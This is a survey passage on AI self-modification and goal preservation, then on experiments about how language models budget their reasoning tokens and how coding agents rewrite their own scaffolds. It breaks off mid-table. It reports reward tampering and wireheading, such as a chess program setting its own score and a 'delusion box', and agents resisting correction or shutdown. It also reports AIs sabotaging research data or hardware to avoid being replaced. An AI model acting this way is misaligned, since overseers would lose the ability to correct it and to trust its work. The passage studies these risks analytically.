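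The case for self-improvement is that an agent spends resources on an improvement once and can then use it a very large number of times. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that a system should therefore find and install efficiency improvements early, since it benefits from them for the rest of its life.

A long life also makes a bad change very harmful. Suppose a rewrite makes the delivery robot's planner faster but also makes the robot care more about short routes than about delivering parcels. Every later round would go badly by the robot's present standard. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, concludes that such systems will deliberate carefully before they modify themselves. They will study their own design and write down their goals explicitly, so that later versions serve the same goals. One example is an agent that loves books but could become, through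 a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, an agent that burns them. That outcome is terrible by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might concern its own stored utility function, for example that the function have the value zero. The function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm it, and show that desire to its rival as a deterrent. In all three cases, the change serves the goal the agent had before the change.

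The premise that the system maximises expected utility is the easiest to doubt. Omohundro defends it by pointing out that agents that don't do this can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up no better off. A self-improving system has a reason to remove such faults, but only when the repair uses fewer resources than the fault would. The strength of the drives is also disputed. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), the philosopher Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards such behaviour. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, but no reason to think an agent is more likely than not to choose to survive.

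### Three ways to value a future in which the agent has changed

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tests the argument in a formal model. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. Utility $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as utility now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so the agent's expected total discounted utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

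Suppose the robot's utility at each step is the share of parcels it delivers on time, which is 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It could replace this utility function with one that always returns 1. It would finish the current step as usual, then stay parked because it would have no reason to drive. Whether the robot would prefer the replacement depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

| Agent | Judges later steps by | Expects later actions to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
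|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or its later one | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 8 | 0.8 |

A hedonistic agent replaces its utility function with one that always gives a perfect score, because it counts the scores that its later self will award. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that plays through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. From then on the program has no reason to play chess, and it may act only to keep receiving its score.

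An ignorant agent doesn't anticipate that a new utility function or policy will change its behaviour. It is therefore indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same, and may damage itself by accident. Designers can easily build such an agent by assuming that its actions affect only the outside world.

The realistic agent predicts what its changed self would do and judges the result by its present goal. If $h$ is the history before action $a_t$ and $h'$ the history after it, the value of the action is

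$$Q_t(h,a_t) = E\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big].$$

The agent judges outcomes by its present utility function $u_t$, but expects to follow the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that its action installs. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent remains free to make its code faster. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy involves no self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents.

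The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and always picks the best action. It also covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a later version of the robot might have a bad plan for a round it will never drive.

An agent can also keep its utility function and falsify the evidence that goes into it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent overwrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that receives its reward as an observation will use the box to set that reward to 1 permanently. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will do this by the time its probability that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two-thirds when $\bar r = 0.5$. An agent that seeks correct predictions also uses the box, to make its observations predictable. An agent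 that seeks knowledge avoids relying on it because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. In the simple case they analyse, the best reward-seeking agent now behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code, so it stops doing the task. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't exclude this kind of failure. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic chess program might still alter the chessboard software so that it reports wins. Omohundro proposes defining utility by what happens in the world rather than by a register that counts wins, which requires designers who can write that definition.

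### How small errors in choosing can grow

Real agents don't always find the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose choices fall slightly short of it. They call an agent an $\varepsilon$-optimiser if the expected discounted utility of its choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available.

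Suppose the version of the agent that will be running at step $t$ would lose $\delta$ of the utility obtainable from then on. At step 1, that loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An $\varepsilon$-optimiser may overlook any loss up to $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, unless that is more than all the utility there is to lose. The worst-case expected loss at step $t$ is therefore

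$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound starts at 0.01, passes 1 near step 45 and reaches the ceiling of 10 near step 67. For example, the robot might adopt a program that drives perfectly for 66 steps and then stays parked forever. Measured at step 1, the loss is $0.9^{66} \times 10$, or about 0.0096, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so the robot could overlook it. At step 67, the loss is the full 10. A robot that couldn't rewrite itself would still have its original decision procedure at step 67, and in the model that procedure would again come within 0.01 of the best choice.

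The bound is an average, and in unlucky cases the loss can come much sooner. The robot might adopt a program that works normally unless a rare event happens at the first step, and then fails forever. If the event has a probability of 0.001, the average loss is only 0.009, but the robot loses 9 of its 10 units whenever the event occurs. (Tětek and colleagues give a similar example, apparently with the rare and common events swapped.)

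Slight errors in the agent's beliefs, by contrast, persist but don't compound. The agent still chooses the best action according to its beliefs, and it rejects any successor that those beliefs imply is worse. The same is true of slight errors in its utility function or discount factor.

| Error | Worst-case loss at the start | Worst-case loss at step 67 | Most there is to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
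| Choices fall short by up to 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Utility is wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Discount factor is 0.9 but should be 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 20 |

These figures follow from the paper's formulas with $\gamma = 0.9$. A steady loss can still be large. In this example, the robot can lose more than two-fifths of the available utility from the beginning if it has the wrong discount factor.

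Discounting causes the growth in the first row because it makes distant harm look negligible when the agent chooses. An agent that discounts less deteriorates more slowly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of the same relative size, a thousandth of the ceiling, could not reach the ceiling until about step 689. Someone who really cares as little about the distant future as the formula implies need not worry about this, since the total loss at step 1 never exceeds $\varepsilon$. But if designers discount only because long-run planning takes too much computation, the agent can satisfy the objective they gave it while drifting far from what they wanted.

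The result rests on these assumptions:

- Each error has a maximum size, and the model doesn't consider how likely errors of different sizes are.
- The agent can make any change to itself at any step.
- Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification, and a modification affects the world only through the agent's later actions.
- Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, the future has no end, and the agent discounts it exponentially.
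- The agent is separate from its environment and modifies itself through special actions.
- Nobody corrects the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour.

Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and say their results don't imply that every such agent will perform this badly. Their assumption about correction matters a great deal in practice, because an owner who found the robot parked on step 67 could restore the old version if the robot allowed it.

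### The case for declining to improve

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from Omohundro's view of goals but reaches a different conclusion about self-improvement. A more capable AI with different goals could be dangerous to the AI that built it for the same reasons it could be dangerous to people. Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "want" and "fear" to describe how an AI would act, without assuming that it has feelings.

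Suppose people train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal, which is how it earned its rewards. The AI then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. It makes more paper clips, so it is an improvement by the original reward, but it would use up metal that the first AI wants to bend. Copying the reward function didn't copy the goal, which is spread across billions of parameters that neither people nor the AI can fully interpret.

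Researchers have observed this kind of mismatch, called goal misgeneralisation, in simple systems. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI received rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

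Whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on which abilities it acquires first. If it recognises the danger of improving itself before it can align a successor with its own goals, it may make some early improvements but will then pause until it can. If it learns to align successors first, it has no reason to pause. Salib considers recognising the danger the easiest step, followed by self-improvement and then alignment, because most people can understand the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can decide whether to improve themselves.

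Salib adds that it would be good news if alignment were easier than self-improvement, because people can already improve AI and should then be able to align it too. That conclusion doesn't follow if an AI can pass on its goals using methods that people don't have.

### The same calculation with different estimates

Omohundro and Salib both have the agent compare futures by its present goals. Let $V$ be the value of carrying on unchanged, $V_+$ the value if the agent improves and keeps its goals, and $W$ the value if it improves but its goals change. If $q$ is the probability that they change and $C$ the cost of the work, the agent should improve itself when

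$$(1-q)V_+ + qW - C > V.$$

Suppose the robot expects to deliver 10,000 more parcels with its current design, 12,000 with a new design that keeps its goals, and none with a new design that changes them. Ignoring the resources needed for the redesign, it should adopt the new design if $q$, the probability that its goals change, is below one in six. At $q = 0.3$, it would expect to deliver only 8,400 parcels with the new design, so it should keep its current one.

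The robot could also look for a way to check the new design first. A perfect check would let it adopt the design in 70% of cases and stay as it is in the rest, averaging 11,400 parcels. A check is therefore worth up to 1,400 parcels to the robot, for the same reason that Howard's clairvoyant was worth paying. Omohundro expects capable systems to study themselves until they can make such changes safely. Salib expects this to be about as hard for them as aligning AI is for people. Most replies to Salib change one of the quantities in the formula.

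**Small edits.** Many improvements don't affect an agent's goals. The robot could replace a subroutine with a faster one and prove that both give identical results, without trusting a successor's future proofs. Here $q$ is close to zero, and Salib's examples, which mostly involve retraining a network, don't apply.

Small edits that carry some risk are harder to judge, because a small gain justifies only a small risk. For a 1% gain, the robot should accept less than a 1% chance of losing its goals. Nineteen such edits would make it about 21% more productive. If each had a 0.5% chance of changing the robot's goals, the chance that at least one did would be 9%. The series would still be worthwhile, but only if the robot could reliably estimate such a small risk.

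An agent also can't count on undoing a bad edit. Salib, writing as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that an agent that edits itself runs the same risk as one that builds a successor, because the changed agent would want to keep its new goals. An outside supervisor could restore the old version, but the changed agent would have a reason to resist.

An AI could gain power by running many exact copies of itself, all with the same goals. Salib replies that those goals may refer to the AI itself. If each copy wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, the copies are rivals. Salib thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Copying is much safer for an AI whose goal is that parcels arrive, no matter who delivers them. Even then, Omohundro expects a system to want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its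 own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

Salib accepts that running the same program on faster hardware is a lower-risk way to improve. But an AI might have to build a chip factory to get that hardware, which people could notice, and thinking much faster might alter its priorities. The first obstacle is weak if the AI can use faster chips that already exist.

**Competition.** Declining is attractive only if the agent can carry on as before. If a rival's more capable AI would soon replace the robot, $V$ might fall to 1,000 parcels, and the new design would be worth adopting even with a 90% chance that it changed the robot's goals. Salib answers that AIs may cooperate better than people do. They might show each other their code, or predict the decisions of exact copies, and at first there may be only a few of them. But showing code helps only if another AI can use it to predict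 what the first will do. In Salib's argument, successors are dangerous because neural networks lack interpretability, and predicting a network's behavior from its code would require much of that same interpretability.

People may also decide whether an AI works on its successor. A commenter in the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* accepts that an AI might be unable to align a successor, but expects its developers to have it work on one anyway, and says this has in some ways already started. Salib's argument covers improvement that an AI undertakes for its own ends, so it gives little assurance about an AI that works on its successor because its developers trained it to.

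**Myopia.** An agent that cares only about the near future has little reason to protect its goals for later or to make improvements with slow benefits, so it is most likely to accept changes with quick benefits and delayed harms. The robot that parks itself forever from step 67 at $\gamma = 0.9$ is an extreme case. An agent that is ignorant in Everitt and colleagues' sense wouldn't notice the risk. Salib thinks an AI that understands itself well enough to do advanced AI research would notice it, but accepts that people might use narrower systems without that understanding to improve AI.

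### Why an agent that protects its goals may resist correction

The same formula applies when a person proposes the change. If someone tried to make Omohundro's chess robot play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to fix a mistake in its original utility function, because the corrected agent would do worse by the original function.

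Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like. An agent uses its own goals to judge what counts as an improvement, even if its designers see those goals as flaws.

Giving the agent a harmless goal does not help much. Clark argues that if an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, the possibility that people will overrule it lowers its expected success, whatever the goal is. An agent devoted to human welfare would have no reason to kill people, but it might still try to make its overseers less likely to intervene. Clark derives an incentive to avoid being overruled, but whether an agent acts on it depends on its other options and what it would give up by taking them.

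An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to let a person overrule it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants a delivery made by a mountain road. The trip is worth 10 if the owner wants it and −10 otherwise, so going regardless has an expected value of 2. If the owner knows whether the trip is wanted and can stop the robot, the expected value is 6, because the robot makes only wanted trips. Deferring is worth the difference of 4, for the same reason that calculating at the swing bridge was worth a minute's delay. Clark notes that this works only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the person acts rationally.

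Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning about people's values changes the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. In the mountain-road example, by contrast, the robot's goal of doing what its owner wants stays fixed, and learning changes only its beliefs about what the owner wants.

An agent that declines to improve itself might also try to stop people from building better ones. Salib suggests that AIs afraid of being replaced could do this by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. This sabotage might keep people from building a dangerous system, but it would also keep them from replacing a faulty AI with a safer one.

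Correction can fail even if the agent never tries to resist it. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that adjusts to both task rewards and human feedback. A series of edits improves its task performance while gradually reducing the weight it gives to feedback, so it still accepts corrections but changes less in response to each one. They propose testing for this loss of responsiveness by giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much it learns from them. For the delivery robot, that would mean checking after each rewrite whether the same instruction from its owner still changes its routes.

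## Experiments on whether language models weigh the cost of their own thinking

A language model generates text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out long working, often hidden from the user, made up of reasoning tokens. Like the delivery robot's extra planning time, these tokens may improve the result, but each one takes time and computing power. Each new token is also computed from all the earlier ones, so the total computation grows faster than the number of tokens.

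### What reasoning tokens buy

Some problems can't be solved without many reasoning tokens. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified language model in which only a fixed amount of information from the earlier text can reach each new token. They proved that for some tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. In practice, the number of tokens used by the reasoning model GPT-5.2 grew at roughly this rate, and performance fell substantially when the researchers set the token budget too low. But leading models often used far more tokens than the theory requires, so some of those tokens were unnecessary.

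Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 runs of language models on seven benchmarks. In the runs with reasoning, reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost. They also compared accuracy at different effort settings, which many models have and which make them reason for longer when raised. The token multipliers below are derived from the paper's efficiency scores.

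| Model and task | Change in effort | Tokens generated | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, competition mathematics | Medium to extra high | × 2.3 | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, academic knowledge | Medium to extra high | × 5.9 | +1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2, programming | Medium to extra high | × 3.3 | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.5, graduate-level science | High to extra high | × 1.7 | +0.3 points |
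| DeepSeek V4 Pro, graduate-level science | High to maximum | × 2.7 | −1.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, expert questions | High to maximum | × 1.6 | +2.4 points |

The science benchmark has 198 questions, so a 1.7-point drop amounts to only three or four questions. That is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, but the table as a whole shows strongly diminishing returns.

Compared with no reasoning, reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as competition mathematics. It helped much less on hard questions that mainly test knowledge, because more thinking can't reliably supply a fact the model never learned. The difficulty of a question is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning to use on it.

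In these runs, people chose the effort setting. To ration its own reasoning, a model needs three separate abilities. It must estimate how difficult a problem is, meaning how likely it is to solve it and how many tokens that will take. It must estimate the gain from more thought, which may be close to zero for both easy and hopeless problems. And it must act on these estimates by stopping, skipping a problem or moving on, because correctly rating a problem as hopeless saves no tokens if the model works on it anyway.

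### Predicting success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models' estimates of their own success separately from their actions. They first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except in the Claude family.

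Each model then chose whether to accept each of nine programming contracts, offered one at a time. An accepted contract earned the model $1 if it succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed. The model could solve about half of them. With perfect foresight, it would accept only those and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. A model that estimated a 70% chance of success on every contract should accept them all, and would earn nothing on average.

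The models' decisions were close to the best ones given their own estimates, so the poor results came mainly from the estimates. Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts. Its profits rose because it turned down more of the contracts it had rated lower, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero.

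Progress on a task didn't reliably improve the estimates either. In a third experiment, ten models worked on software problems that required many steps, and gave a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. By the end, only four of the ten models had become significantly better at telling their successes from their failures.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but achieved only 22%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates from a standard review afterwards, though the differences were not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the result gave the best-calibrated estimates, meaning closest to the real success rates.

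Newer models still overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' predicted and actual success on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average prediction was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

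### Planning before the work begins

An agent with several problems to solve also has to compare them. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) gave models a token limit and a set of problems with point values. Before solving anything, each model had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. The researchers had already recorded which problems the same model could solve and how many tokens it had used, so they could compare its plan with the best possible one. This removes differences in problem-solving ability from the score.

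The experiments covered 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge. The models' plans fell well short of the best possible ones, and extended reasoning did not consistently improve them. Scores dropped substantially when the token allocations were binding, so that a model that allocated 1,900 tokens to a problem that had taken it 2,000 got no points and still lost the 1,900.

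The budgeting errors persisted even when the set contained only problems the model had already solved. Misjudging which problems were solvable can't explain those errors, so the models must have misjudged how many tokens the problems needed or divided the budget badly. Some of the shortfall may be due to chance, because a model can use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem from one attempt to the next.

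Of the tests described so far, binding allocations come closest to measuring whether a model can estimate the gain from more thought. A model earns no points for a problem until it has allocated enough tokens to finish the solution, and tokens beyond that add nothing. But the plan also depends on several other estimates, so a low score doesn't show which one was wrong.

### Exams with one shared budget

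Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, studied what models do while solving problems rather than what they plan beforehand. They set exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. The model saw every question and its point value at the start, and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could answer questions in any order and return to ones it had skipped.

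The seven models were two small DeepSeek-R1 models, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. None was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results may not hold for those.

Fan and colleagues varied the order of the questions and their point values. They roughly estimated effort by counting the tokens between one mention of a question number and the next. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two rankings are unrelated. When correlating effort with position, they controlled for difficulty, and vice versa.

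| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent less on the later ones, especially in long exams. In exams of 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%. Harder questions did get more tokens, but less so as more questions shared the budget. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models kept working on a hard question once they were in the middle of it, rather than setting tokens aside for it in advance.

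A good strategy would favour questions that yield many points per token. A 12-point question that takes 3,000 tokens yields 4 points per thousand, while a 5-point question that takes 5,000 yields 1. To estimate these yields, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt every question separately with a large budget. In 10-question exams arranged from easy to hard, with random point values, the questions a model worked on overlapped with the best choices by 59%, the same as chance, and with the earliest questions by 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the model had failed even with the large budget.

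When told to plan how they would use the budget, the five smaller models increased the share of questions they worked on by 9 to 14 percentage points. But planning didn't improve their priorities. In exams of 20 questions, the correlation between the order in which models worked on questions and the questions' position in the exam only fell from 0.64 to 0.60, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that they could skip questions helped about half as much as the instruction to plan. A hint to recheck answers didn't help.

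In the most revealing test, the easiest questions were worth the most points. Answering them in the given order was therefore close to the best strategy when the easy questions came first, but a bad one when the hard questions did. The two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly followed the given order in both cases, and scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when the hard questions came first.

Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model solved each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average with the shared budget. With 20 questions, all seven models scored lower with the shared budget, by 5.0 points on average. The equal split also spares the model from handling several questions in one text. In a smaller experiment with programming questions, four of the models followed the given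 order almost exactly, and their effort was again nearly unrelated to how many points each question was worth.

The models failed to act on the point values even though these were printed in the exam and didn't have to be estimated. This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models acted sensibly on their own estimates. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked about each choice in a separate question, whereas a model taking an exam has to interrupt its reasoning to consider whether to continue. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is uncertain.

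### Training models to ration

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training reward on the value of computation. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer and $z$ a chain of reasoning of length $l(z)$, the reward is

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and $\gamma$ sets the cost of a token. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helps, and the third is its cost.

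The model generated four chains for each training question. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them and repeated the process for five rounds. The second term is the same for every chain on a question, so it didn't affect which ones were kept. In effect, the method compares chains and favours those that help the most for their length, without requiring the model to output an estimate of the gain.

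The main comparison was with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning chain that reaches the right answer, however long it is. On science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.5% with the new method, using an average of 146 reasoning tokens, and 61.9% with STaR, using 215. A smaller Llama model scored 50.1% with the new method, using 171 tokens, and 47.4% with STaR, using 223. The margins of error for the scores overlap, so the clear result is the 23% to 32% reduction in tokens.

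To check whether the trained models achieved this saving by shortening all their reasoning equally, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that the original model could answer without reasoning (easy) from those it couldn't (hard). The trained models used up to 50% fewer tokens on the easy questions than on the hard ones, a larger difference than with STaR. This shows that they adjusted their effort to the difficulty of each question, but the experiment had no budget shared across questions.

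*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) takes an approach closer to the anytime algorithms described earlier. It uses examples written by a language model to prompt for better intermediate answers and measures the quality obtained per token. This can reduce the quality lost by stopping early, but it doesn't test whether the model stops at the right time.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to divide a token budget among three mathematics problems presented in a fixed order. Before each problem, the model either predicted whether its solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or skipped the problem. It was first trained on examples labelled according to how many tokens it had actually used, or labelled "skip" if it had repeatedly failed the problem. Reinforcement learning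 then rewarded it for each correct answer whose length matched the prediction. Skipping brought no direct reward, so it helped only by leaving more tokens for later problems.

The table gives average scores out of 3 on papers that put harder problems early. The training budget was 1,024 tokens.

| Model and method | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 0.49 | 0.15 |
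| Same model, predicts costs without training | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Same model, trained only for correct answers | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Same model, ROI-Reasoning | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

With a budget of 512 tokens, the trained model beat much larger models that had only been told about the budget. On one exam, it skipped a competition geometry problem and solved the two easier problems that followed. There were also gains on exams with four or five problems, and with versions of the method trained on multiple-choice questions and programming.

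Most of the improvement, however, came from training for correct answers. That training alone raised the score at 512 tokens from 0.15 to 0.68, and predicting costs added another 0.25. At 1,024 tokens, the model did slightly better without the cost predictions, which seem to have helped mainly when the budget was tighter than in training.

The predicted length category matched the actual one 87% to 92% of the time. This overstates the model's foresight, because it wrote the prediction first and could then adjust the length of its solution to match. Zhao and colleagues also rescored the answers, giving more points for harder problems, and their method still did best at 512 tokens. But the model didn't know about those points when it answered, so this doesn't show that it would respond to point values better than the models in Fan and colleagues' exams did.

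### Giving control to a separate part of the system

Designers can also leave the model unchanged and put the decisions in a separate controller. In *CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree. An evaluator scores each branch on the quality of its steps and on confidence in its answer. The controller then extends, drops or repairs a branch, gives a branch's answer, or declines to answer. It uses a formula much like UCB1, a bandit rule, to choose which branch to extend. Hay and colleagues criticised the use of UCB1 for this kind of choice.

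With Claude-4.5 and at most 16 model calls per problem, the system averaged 79.3% across 15 benchmarks. The strongest alternative, a tree search guided by scores for each step, averaged 76.3% under the same limit. On one mathematics benchmark, letting the system drop branches raised its score from 88.2% to 92.8% and cut its token use from 9,850 to 5,280. But elsewhere the paper reports a score of 85.3% on this benchmark with a budget of 64, which is hard to reconcile with 92.8% at 16.

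The evaluator rates the quality of the reasoning so far, not how much extending it would help. Extending a strong branch may add nothing, and a weak branch may need only a small correction. The rules for stopping and repairing partly make up for this.

The Meta-Reasoning Agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* comes closer to comparing gains with the resources used. Its controller directs "workers", which are either single model calls or coding agents. In each cycle, the controller summarises what the run has established, proposes next steps, judges which one is worth its share of the remaining budget, and assigns it to the workers. The controller is prompted to make this judgement rather than calculating it. The controller's calls and the workers' calls count towards the same budget.

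The experiment compared this agent with a Direct Control Agent, which had the same workers but made each decision in a single call that included the run's full history. The budget was 1,200 calls for rebuilding a program from its documentation and observed behaviour and 100 calls for the other tasks. Each cell shows the direct control score first, then the meta-reasoning score.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
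|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Visual puzzles | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long chains of reasoning | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The controller was often better than the workers at recognising correct work. On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's assessments did so 88% of the time. The experiment did not test the controller's estimates of what further work would gain. It also introduced several changes at once, including separate decision stages and a shorter summary of the run, so it doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

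Both agents were allowed 1,200 calls when rebuilding programs with GPT-5.5, but direct control stopped after about 18% of them, while meta-reasoning used at least 89%. Meta-reasoning's extra 7.8 points took about five times as many calls. More calls alone may not have been enough to produce that gain, since direct control with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as its allowance grew and gained only 2.6 points. With an allowance of just 400 calls, meta-reasoning with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% and direct control scored 62.7%, probably because the meta-reasoning controller used calls that the workers needed. The scores did not penalize calls within the allowance, so they can't show whether 7.8 points were worth five times the computation.

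## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2025, several research groups have built coding agents that edit their own code over many rounds. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. In all the experiments below, the model's weights stay fixed and the agent rewrites only the scaffold. A better scaffold can still help the model use its abilities more fully.

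### The common loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one simple agent, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
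3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The acceptance gate in the last step lets through almost any working agent, so most of the selection happens when the system picks a parent. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children is picked with a probability proportional to

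$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children gets about the same weight as one that solves 20% and has none. This keeps the search from spending all its time on one successful agent.

The starting agent could run commands, but it could view or replace only whole files. Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on a set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems in Python projects. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. A separate run with the model o3-mini raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

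Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
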